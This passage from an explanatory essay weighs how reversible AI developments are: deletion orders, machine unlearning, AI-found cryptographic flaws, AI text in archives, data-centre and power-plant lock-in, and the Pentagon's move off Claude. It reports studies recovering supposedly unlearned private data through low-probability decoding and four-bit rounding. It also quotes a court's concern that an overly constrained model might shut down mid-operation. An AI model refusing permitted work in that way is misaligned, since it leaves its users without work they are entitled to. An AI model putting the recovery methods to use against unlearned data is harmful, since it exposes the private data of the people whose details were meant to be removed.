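Orders to delete models built from unlawful data can be out of proportion to the wrong. They usually cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" from that data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a few unlawful photos among billions of lawful ones would require deleting the whole model, even if they had contributed nothing to it. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. The FTC may be losing interest in it. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador describing deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme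 measures".

Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. In April 2026, twelve years later, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company said it had never shared the data, but it did not say how long the models had been in use. Deleting them ended only whatever use was still going on.

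### Making a model forget

A less drastic remedy is machine unlearning, adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Recent tests suggest that the usual methods often hide the data instead of removing it.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They trained a model until it could recite every detail, then used five unlearning methods to remove some of the details. After one method, the model answered questions about the postcodes chosen for removal with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. But the method had worked by making the correct characters the model's least likely answers, so the researchers recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information by choosing the least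 likely letter or digit at each step.

Another method taught the model to reply "I don't know". Its score for forgetting years of birth was 82%, but this fell to 3% when the researchers allowed only years as answers. A third method resisted better, though traces of the data remained.

The postcode test involved only five invented people, and the models had about seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest ones. The comparison with a clean model is more persuasive. When Hu and colleagues trained a model without the chosen details and questioned it in the same way, its answers stayed around the level of chance, so the recovered data must have come from the "unlearned" models rather than from lucky guesses.

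Compression can also restore data that a model was made to forget. Companies often round a model's parameters to four bits each to cut the cost of running it. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found that this restored content in models that had passed a forgetting test before rounding, while rounding to eight bits did not. This is probably because unlearning changes each parameter very little. For one model with eight billion parameters, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the typical change at about 0.000001 and the rounding step at about 0.00084, more than 800 times as large. Most parameters therefore round to the value they would have had without the unlearning.

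Compression does not always undo unlearning. In tests by Hu and colleagues, compression alone recovered little of the private data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a newer method that kept most of its effect after four-bit rounding. Memorization of book passages fell slightly after rounding, but two measures of memorization of news articles rose by about 5 and 9 points.

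The dependable way to remove data from a model is to train it again without that data. This is a true reversal, but it is expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Retraining also works only for the copies the company controls, so if it had already published the weights, every downloaded copy would still contain the data.

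### Discoveries

Keeping a discovery secret does not stop someone else from making it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses that each company had discovered on its own in cryptography now used to secure internet traffic. Both were testing unreleased models at the time. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed", so other researchers or other countries' AI systems could find them too.

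The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. This gives people more time to respond, although attackers now know from the announcement that there is something to look for. The lasting remedy is to replace the cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already published "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to move sooner.

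Keeping a weakness secret matters less when it puts nobody at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms had already begun.

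The harm therefore depends on whether organisations replace vulnerable systems before criminals rediscover the attack. If a bank changes its systems in 2027 and criminals work out the attack in 2028, the bank's new messages are safe, but its old ones may not be. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the change still has them, and the upgrade does not protect those copies if the attack can decrypt them.

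### AI-written text in the public record

AI-written text is mixing into the written record in a similar way. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, and estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. By late 2024, a detector run by the marketing firm Graphite classed about half of the new English-language web articles in its sample as mainly AI-written. Text that a chatbot only polished counts toward the first figure but probably not the second. Both figures predate much of the growth in AI use.

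Removing AI-written articles from an archive afterwards only partly works. Suppose one holds a million articles, half of them by AI, and a detector wrongly rejects 1% of the human articles and misses 10% of the AI ones. The filtered archive would contain 495,000 human articles and 50,000 AI articles, so about 9% of it would still be AI-written, and nobody would know which articles those were.

Text collected before 2022 is valuable to anyone who studies how people write, because it predates the spread of AI-generated text. Robyn Speer, who maintained a database of how often people use words in many languages, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI text had polluted its sources. People often compare older text to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which makers of radiation detectors prized because later steel contained traces of fallout. Fallout decays, and new steel is now clean enough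 for most instruments, but an unlabelled AI article from 2025 will be no easier to identify in 2060. Libraries can still preserve the older web indefinitely by keeping dated copies of it.

### Carbon dioxide

The data centres that run AI add carbon dioxide to the air when their electricity comes from fossil fuels, and new power plants commit their owners to more of it. Oceans and plants absorb some of the gas quickly and the rest very slowly. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used a curve for the share of an emission still in the air after *t* years, which is roughly

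0.22 + 0.22e^(−t/394) + 0.28e^(−t/37) + 0.28e^(−t/4.3).

About 60% of emitted carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere after 20 years, 41% after a century and 24% after a thousand years. The first half disappears in about 45 years, but the next halving takes more than 700. About 22% remains until reactions with rock and sediment remove it over many thousands of years.

Carbon dioxide emissions, unlike the publication of a file, can be undone by removing the gas from the air. Doing this with machines has cost from several hundred to more than a thousand dollars per tonne. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for a year from gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions. Removing them at $500 a tonne would cost $175 million, while the electricity itself, at $60 per megawatt-hour, would have cost about $53 million. Waiting for natural absorption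 does not reduce the removal cost much, because the oceans release some of what they absorbed once the amount in the air falls, so a full reversal requires removing roughly as much as was emitted.

### Irreversible events and irreversible harms

An event can be irreversible even when someone can still stop or repair the harm it causes, so the table rates the event and the harm separately. The last column is a judgement about how long a determined effort would take to stop most of the further harm.

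| Event | Restoring the earlier condition | Stopping most further harm |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Permanent | Slow where defences can improve; otherwise permanent |
| A company trains a model on personal data and keeps the only copy | Fast, by deleting or retraining it | Fast |
| Attackers learn of a cryptographic weakness | Permanent | Fast to slow for new messages; permanent for recorded ones |
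| Unlabelled AI text enters archives | Permanent | Fast where older copies will do; otherwise permanent |
| Power plants emit carbon dioxide | Generational, because removal is possible but costly | Generational |

A harm can also be permanent when the system that caused it is easy to shut down. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC's complaint, staff followed innocent customers, searched them and accused them in public, sometimes in front of their families. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid could easily turn off the system and delete its files, but it could not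 undo the public accusations.

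## Data centres, power plants and the debts behind them

Unlike a published file, a data centre stays in one place, and its owner can switch it off at any time. Owners rarely do, even when they regret the investment, because a data centre earns something while it runs and almost nothing once it stops. The same is true of the power plants that supply it.

### Why regretted investments keep running

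Suppose a company builds a 1,000-megawatt gas power plant for $2.5 billion. Fuel and upkeep cost $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. If the plant runs at 60% of its capacity, repaying the construction cost over 30 years at 8% interest adds $42 per MWh, so the company breaks even at $72. Then fewer data centres open than the company expected, and the price falls to $50.

The company now loses $22 on every MWh and would have been better off not building the plant. But closing it would save only $30 per MWh in running costs and give up $50 in income, and the company would still owe the construction debt. The plant generates about 5.3 million MWh a year, so the company is about $105 million a year better off running it than closing it. Closing makes sense only if the price falls below $30 per MWh.

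A cleaner plant therefore has to be very cheap to replace an existing one. In *Assessing carbon lock-in*, Erickson (2015) assumes that an owner retires a plant early when the full cost of a new low-carbon one, including construction, falls to the old plant's running cost. Liebowitz and Margolis compared old and new machines in the same way. Erickson estimated that a carbon price of about $20 per tonne would make it worthwhile to replace gas plants, and about $30 would do the same for coal plants. For a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, $20 per tonne adds only $8 to the cost per MWh. The estimate is over ten years old and depends heavily on the price of gas, but it suggests that a moderate tax could close plants that the market alone would keep open.

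### How long the parts last

AI companies are spending heavily on such assets. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, though some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, in some cases for decades. These commitments are not yet sunk costs, because companies can sometimes pay to get out of them.

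The assets wear out at very different rates.

| Asset | Usual working life | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5 to 6 years in company accounts | Other computing firms |
| Data-centre buildings | 25 to 40 years, with new cooling and electrical equipment along the way | Other computing firms, and few others |
| Gas power plants | 30 years or more | Anyone on the same grid |
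| Transmission lines | 40 years or more, with repairs | Anyone the line can reach |

Microsoft said in January 2026 that about two-thirds of its capital spending that quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly chips. If all four companies split $730 billion the same way, they would spend about $490 billion on equipment due for replacement around 2032 and $240 billion on assets that could still be standing in 2050.

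Much of the computing capacity behind AI would therefore disappear if companies stopped renewing it, though this might take more than six years. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling, uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $2 an hour when new, the rent could fall by more than 90% before it no longer covered the electricity. Owners usually replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same power supply. In a slump, with fewer new chips on sale and power to spare, they would have less reason to replace them. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

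### The emissions of one gas plant

The 1,000-megawatt plant emits

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 × 0.4 tonnes per MWh ≈ 2.1 million tonnes

of carbon dioxide a year, or about 63 million tonnes over 30 years. Researchers call such a total the plant's "committed emissions". In a review of the subject, Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, cite an estimate that every 12,000 megawatts of new gas capacity commits about a billion tonnes. That is 83 million tonnes per 1,000 megawatts, which this plant would emit if it ran for 40 years.

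The forecast total depends on when the owner closes the plant. If the owner of the example plant closed it after 15 years, it would emit about 32 million tonnes instead of 63 million. If the owner instead kept it as a backup after that, running at 20% of capacity on still or cloudy days, the total would be 42 million. In either case, much of what it had already emitted would stay in the air for centuries. Seto and colleagues report that the world's existing power plants would emit another 98 billion tonnes if each ran for 20 years, 307 billion if each ran for 40, and 578 billion if each ran for 60.

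When a power plant closes early, someone has to bear the loss. In 2015, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall opened a coal plant at Moorburg in Hamburg that had cost about €3 billion to build. It stopped selling electricity from the plant less than six years later, after winning an auction in which the German government paid owners to close coal plants. The payment covered only a small part of the construction cost, so Vattenfall bore most of the loss.

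A "stranded asset" is one that loses its value before the end of its expected life. Seto and colleagues distinguish between stranded investment, which is construction cost the owner has not yet recovered, and stranded profit, which is income the owner had hoped for. Closing a young plant strands both, while closing an old one strands only profit. Owners are therefore likely to demand less compensation as a plant ages, whereas many other obstacles to reversal grow with time. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024, but most of its coal plants were already decades old.

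Most of the gas plants that developers have proposed for AI do not exist yet. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts 189 gigawatts of planned American gas capacity that would power data centres directly. On the assumptions above, those plants would emit about 12 billion tonnes over 30 years. But Jaffe (2026) notes in *Spurred by data centers, gas turbine capacity soars in the U.S.* that only 16.9 gigawatts were under construction. Those plants would emit about 1.1 billion tonnes over the same period.

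Nobody knows how much of the rest will be built. Martos told Axios that it was "nearly impossible nowadays to guess" which proposals had a real chance (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, 2026). Turbines are scarce, and local opposition is growing. Rives and Dlin (2026) found that American plans for new fossil-fuel plants lost momentum in the second quarter of 2026, after about two years of rapid growth.

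### Carbon lock-in

Countries often don't find it easier to leave fossil fuels as their power plants age, even if older plants cost less to close. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) explains this by describing power plants as part of a "techno-institutional complex", a large technical system together with the companies, regulators, professions and habits that have grown up around it.

In Unruh's account of American electricity, regulators approve a new plant, and the larger system makes electricity cheaper and more reliable. People then use more of it, and inventors find new uses for it. To meet the extra demand, regulators approve another plant. Universities train engineers in the established technology, and banks prefer to lend to companies that already use it. Regulators fear losing their jobs over a blackout, so they favour equipment they know. Owners also lobby to protect what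 they have. So if an old plant closes, another of the same kind is likely to replace it.

Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent, citing how canals lost their freight to railways, which later lost much of it to lorries. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argued that escape may require forces from outside the system. The theory is hard to test because it includes no measure of how strong a lock-in is. Events since then have supported it only in part. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2000 to about a sixth in the mid-2020s, which is quick for a locked-in system. But gas replaced much of the coal, so the country still relies on fossil fuels.

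In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment with funding from the German government, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) apply the idea to AI. They describe how ways of thinking can become locked in, as well as buildings and supply chains. Courses, research priorities and industry standards have formed around very large models on specialised chips, so researchers and officials may overlook designs that need less power. Rules can have a similar effect. If a regulator considers only the electricity a model uses directly, developers have little reason to reduce its other environmental harms. Greater efficiency may not reduce electricity demand either. Meta found that its electricity use for AI kept rising as savings led to new uses.

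The assessment also describes a new physical link between the two industries. An oil and gas expert told Schön and colleagues that some data centres wanted direct gas connections and could become major buyers of the fuel. This evidence is thin, since they interviewed only six people, two of them about oil and gas, and offer the interviews as illustrations. But the type of connection affects how hard it is to reverse the build-out. A plant on the public grid will probably keep running if a data centre closes, because it can sell to other customers. A plant that supplies only one site may have no other buyer until someone builds a transmission line to it, so it is a riskier investment but also more likely to close if AI demand falls.

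### Who pays if demand falls short

When a technology company uses its own cash to build a data centre it ends up not needing, its shareholders bear the loss. If it has borrowed or leased, lenders and landlords may bear some of the loss. Meta, for example, sold most of its stake in Hyperion, a vast data centre under construction in Louisiana, to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta leases the site back for an initial four years and can then renew or leave. It has promised the investors a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the site has lost value.

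Households can end up paying for new power plants through their electricity bills, because a regulated utility recovers the cost of an approved plant from its customers over the plant's life. Entergy, Louisiana's largest utility, wants to build ten gas plants of 754 megawatts each to supply Hyperion, according to *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026), an opinion article first published by the Union of Concerned Scientists. State regulators approved three of them in 2025 and plan to vote on the other seven on 16 December 2026. One plant is already over budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026). Local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

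The dispute is largely about timing. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the plants, points out that they should last 30 years, while the original electricity contract runs for only 15 and Meta's lease might let it leave the site after four. Entergy replies in *Supporting strong protections for customers* that Meta is paying for all the new gas capacity "through its contract term", and expects its two agreements with Meta to bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits. Both sides could be right about the first 15 years. Households are mainly at risk after that, or if Meta leaves early and its exit payments don't cover all the remaining costs.

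Suppose one plant costs $2 billion and Entergy recovers the cost in equal yearly amounts over 30 years. After 15 years, $1 billion would remain unrecovered, or about $900 for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, before interest. If Meta left after four years, more than $1.7 billion would remain. The actual loss would be smaller, because the plant could still sell electricity or replace an older one, but Louisiana might not need ten such plants at once. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) puts Hyperion's expected demand at about four times the peak demand of New Orleans.

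Regulators can move this risk back to the companies that create it. In Louisiana, expert witnesses for the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local consumer group asked for a 25-year contract, which would be closer to the life of the plants. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests there fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

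### Investors' losses in earlier booms

A crash in AI shares would not necessarily reduce the use of AI. In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies, and the shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. The companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised at the height of the boom, but they built around 6,000 miles of track, and trains still run on much of it.

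Telecoms companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s by laying far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on an international network, filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Owners who paid so little could sell capacity cheaply and still make money. The first investors in the cables lost nearly everything, but online video later filled the capacity they had funded.

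The closest precedent is the boom in gas plants around 2000. American orders for gas turbines in 2025 were the highest since that year, according to S&P Global. The plants built in the earlier boom bankrupted several of their owners, including Mirant and NRG in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. Most of the plants kept running, and many ran more once shale drilling made gas cheap.

In each case, the crash made the assets cheaper and more attractive to use. The same would probably happen to AI's power plants, grid connections and buildings. Chips are different, because unused fibre from 1999 still worked well in 2010, while an AI chip from 2026 will be far too slow by 2037 standards. Someone who buys a bankrupt data centre in the 2030s may get a cheap building with a good power supply but still have to decide whether new chips are worth the money.

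### Stopping a site before and after it opens

Stopping a project is much easier before construction, when there is little to write off. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

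Some towns voted against a particular data centre project, and others acted before any developer arrived (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Voters' main concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

The votes show that a community can keep its land as it was, but a company that loses in one town can build in the next. State restrictions would be harder to avoid. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. In Texas, the outgoing governor halted new permits in September and his successor campaigned for a moratorium, but several very large sites are under construction. Stopping those would be harder than blocking a project in a local vote, because their builders have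 already spent heavily.

It is hard to find a case where voters or a government closed a large AI data centre that was already running. The nearest examples are bitcoin mines, data centres that earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations. China ordered its mines to close in 2021. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that the country's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from 44% in May to roughly zero in July. By September it was back to about 22%, apparently because some miners had resumed in secret. A determined government could therefore close operating sites within weeks, but much of China's mining moved elsewhere, as miners shipped their machines to the United States and Kazakhstan.

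Closing a facility takes longer where its owners can go to court. In June 2022, New York State refused to renew the air permit of Greenidge, a gas plant that powers a bitcoin mine on the same site. Greenidge appealed and kept running. In November 2025, the state agreed to let it continue with lower emissions.

### Time needed to undo each part

A council or a ballot can cancel a project within months if construction has not started. Removing chips is also fast if their owners agree or a government forces them. If companies only stop buying new chips, computing capacity declines slowly, perhaps over a decade.

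Decisions to build data centres, power plants and transmission lines are slow to reverse. A utility can stop a turbine in a day, but it may need years to replace the electricity and settle who bears the loss. Germany's Moorburg coal plant closed within six years of opening, while Britain took twelve years to give up coal power. A region that has built its grid, pipelines and workforce around gas could take more than twenty years, or about a generation, to end its dependence on it.

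If the assets turn out to be worthless, the money companies spent building them is permanently lost. Regulators can still decide whether shareholders or households bear that loss by repaying the debt.

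## Changing AI suppliers and doing without AI

An AI company's customers can leave more easily than its investors can, because they don't have to repay the debts on its buildings. How easily they can leave depends on whether they change supplier or do without AI. A law firm changes supplier if it switches from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to ChatGPT for checking contracts. If it gives the contracts back to its junior lawyers instead, it is doing without AI, and it needs junior lawyers who still know how to check a contract. Those lawyers are part of its fallback, meaning the people, equipment and organisations that could do a task if AI were unavailable.

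Changing AI suppliers and doing without AI are easy to confuse because both begin with cancelling a subscription. Competition between AI companies makes it easier for a law firm to change supplier, but not to do without AI, because it doesn't keep junior lawyers in practice at the work AI does for them.

### How a technology gets ahead and stays there

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modelled a market in which early luck decides the winner. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone also gains when others use the same technology, because those users might share advice or write add-ons.

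Take a user who prefers B. Technology A is worth *a* to this user and B is worth *b*, and each fellow adopter adds *s*. If A already has n_A users and B has n_B, the newcomer will choose A anyway when

a + s·n_A > b + s·n_B,

or, rearranged, when

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

If b − a = 10 and s = 0.5, a lead of 20 users for A cancels the preference for B, and with one more user, even people who prefer B choose A. From then on, everyone who arrives chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead and A's supporters have an equally strong preference.

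Until then, each new user is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The lead will eventually pass 20 in one direction or the other, after an average of 441 users. If *s* doubles to 1, a lead of 10 is enough to cancel the preference, and the market tips after an average of 121 users.

The order in which users arrive affects the outcome here, as Page's strict definition of path dependence requires. If 21 users who prefer A arrive before 21 who prefer B, all 42 choose A, but if the two groups alternate, the market splits evenly.

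Users in Arthur's model never switch, so the model covers how a market gets locked in but not how it could get out. Suppose that moving from A to B has a switching cost of 4. Someone who already uses A but prefers B will move alone only if A's lead is below (10 − 4)/0.5 = 12. At a lead of 16, a newcomer would choose B while an existing user with the same tastes would stay with A, which is a simple case of hysteresis.

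The model also assumes that the gain from fellow users grows without limit. If it levelled off at 8, no lead could outweigh a preference worth 10, and both technologies would survive. The market for AI chatbots looks more like this. A person gains little when strangers use the same chatbot, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have many users. Colleagues who share prompts and automated tasks gain more from using the same system, but most of that gain is confined to their organisation.

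### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers adopted the layout in the 1870s, when the machines' metal arms could jam. Offices then kept buying QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, by which time jamming was no longer a good reason to keep QWERTY. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

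*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found that the Navy's report did not compare like with like. Dvorak was a Navy officer at the time and may have been involved in the tests. Liebowitz and Margolis gave more weight to a 1956 government trial, in which ten typists needed about 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less with practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Other studies found that the Dvorak layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

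Whether anyone has a reason to switch depends on the size of that advantage. Suppose someone types for 460 hours a year and retraining takes 100 hours. Typing 4% faster would save about 18 hours a year, so recovering the time spent retraining would take five and a half years. Typing 40% faster would save about 131 hours a year and recover that time in nine months.

Anyone with a computer can now change the keyboard layout in its settings, without buying a new machine or persuading an employer to buy one. Hardly anyone does, as we would expect if the gain is small. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore have the stronger case about keyboards. David's account of how typists and offices reinforced each other's choices is still plausible, but QWERTY is a poor example of how much harm such reinforcement can do.

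### Railway gauge and driving side

A whole population can leave a shared standard if someone organises the move. In both examples below, people replaced one standard with another rather than restoring an earlier one, but a reversal would pose the same coordination problem.

Most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, about three inches wider than those in the North. At the boundary, workers had to move freight between trains or fit the wagons with different wheels. A few southern lines switched to the narrower gauge on their own in the early 1880s, which made the old gauge less useful to their neighbours. The remaining companies agreed on a date and a procedure. Their crews spent months hammering in new spikes and adapting the wheels of locomotives and wagons. Then, over about 36 hours from 31 May 1886, they moved one rail inward on some 13,000 miles of track.

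The companies could agree partly because most of them already belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates. Daniel Gross found in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020) that the new gauge drew freight from steamships to railways but did not increase the total shipped, probably because the cartel kept its prices up. An organisation able to coordinate a move out of lock-in can also keep much of the benefit.

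Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suited right-hand traffic. Even so, no driver could switch alone without risking a crash. About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963 and the country spent four years preparing. Workers had to move road signs, rebuild junctions and alter buses. Road accidents fell at first, probably because drivers were more careful, but returned to their earlier level within about two years.

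The switch took hours in both places, but agreeing on it and preparing for it took months in the American South and years in Sweden. Waiting longer would have cost more, because people in both places were still building to the old standard.

### Software built on other software

Companies with old software often do not know what depends on it, whereas railway companies could see all the track they had to change. Many banks and public agencies still run programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. In April 2020, when unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's ageing computers, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

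Suppose a payroll program from 1975 rounds half-cents in an unusual way. Over the years, programmers write a pension program, a tax program and ten others that use its figures and correct for the rounding. If a replacement rounds normally, all twelve programs will still make the correction and produce wrong results. The programmers who added the corrections may have retired without writing down why. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of programs. Ten programs can have 45 pairs that exchange data, while forty can have 780.

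The Commonwealth Bank of Australia took about five years and more than A$1 billion to replace its core banking software. AI coding agents reduce some of this cost because they can read old programs and write new ones. A bank would still have to find out which of the old software's odd results other systems rely on, and run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one.

The same layers can form around an AI model. A company writes prompts that work with one model, sets its checks to catch that model's usual mistakes, and builds other programs that depend on answers in a certain style. However, AI companies regularly retire old models, so even customers who never change supplier have to retest their systems, which gives them practice that few COBOL users had.

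### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 is an unusually large test of changing AI suppliers. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon approved for its classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes".

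On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks.

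In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on those networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models". The rest of the change was harder, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there took months. Kahn also worried that, early on, staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might miss the different ones its replacement made.

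Staff and contractors were reluctant to switch. In March, some of them told Reuters that Claude was better than its rivals and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some users delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle, and the head of technology at one federal agency planned to do the same. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

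Some private companies moved sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups with the same investor had stopped using Claude for defence work and were already replacing it.

The Pentagon finished most of the work sooner than Saunders had estimated. On 10 September, after the original six months had passed, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore (2026), *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). The whole removal therefore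 took less than eight months.

Accounts of Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, are harder to reconcile. Its prompts and automated tasks relied on Anthropic's coding tool, and one of Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton (2026), in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But Reuters reported the same month that the military had used Claude in the conflict with Iran and, according to its sources, was still using it. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but gave no date. Perhaps different services moved at different times, or the rebuilding was easier than the sources feared. Michael and Sankar also had reasons to describe the change as easy, since Michael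 had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven.

They also disagree with some users about quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official mainly blamed the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect AI to their email. The comparison therefore shows how much the surrounding software matters but is weak evidence about which model is better.

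The legal dispute continued during the move. A judge struck down one of two designations in August, but the other stayed in force. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic "back on the right side", and Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). An appeals court upheld the remaining designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

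The case is good evidence that a powerful customer can leave an AI supplier within a year, even against its staff's wishes. Leaving was easier because rivals had models of similar ability and wanted the contract, and because Claude had been on the classified networks for less than two years and mostly worked like a chatbot on top of older software. In another five years, after more offices have built agents on one model, the same order might take much longer to carry out. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and by the end of August its general portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

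The Pentagon never tried to do without AI, so the case cannot show how well it would manage. The closest it came was when some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Having several suppliers protects a buyer less if they all impose the same condition. OpenAI, for example, later added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

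In April 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. The block lasted about four weeks and was the first national test of withdrawing a chatbot. Programmers are convenient to study because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that records every change to a project.

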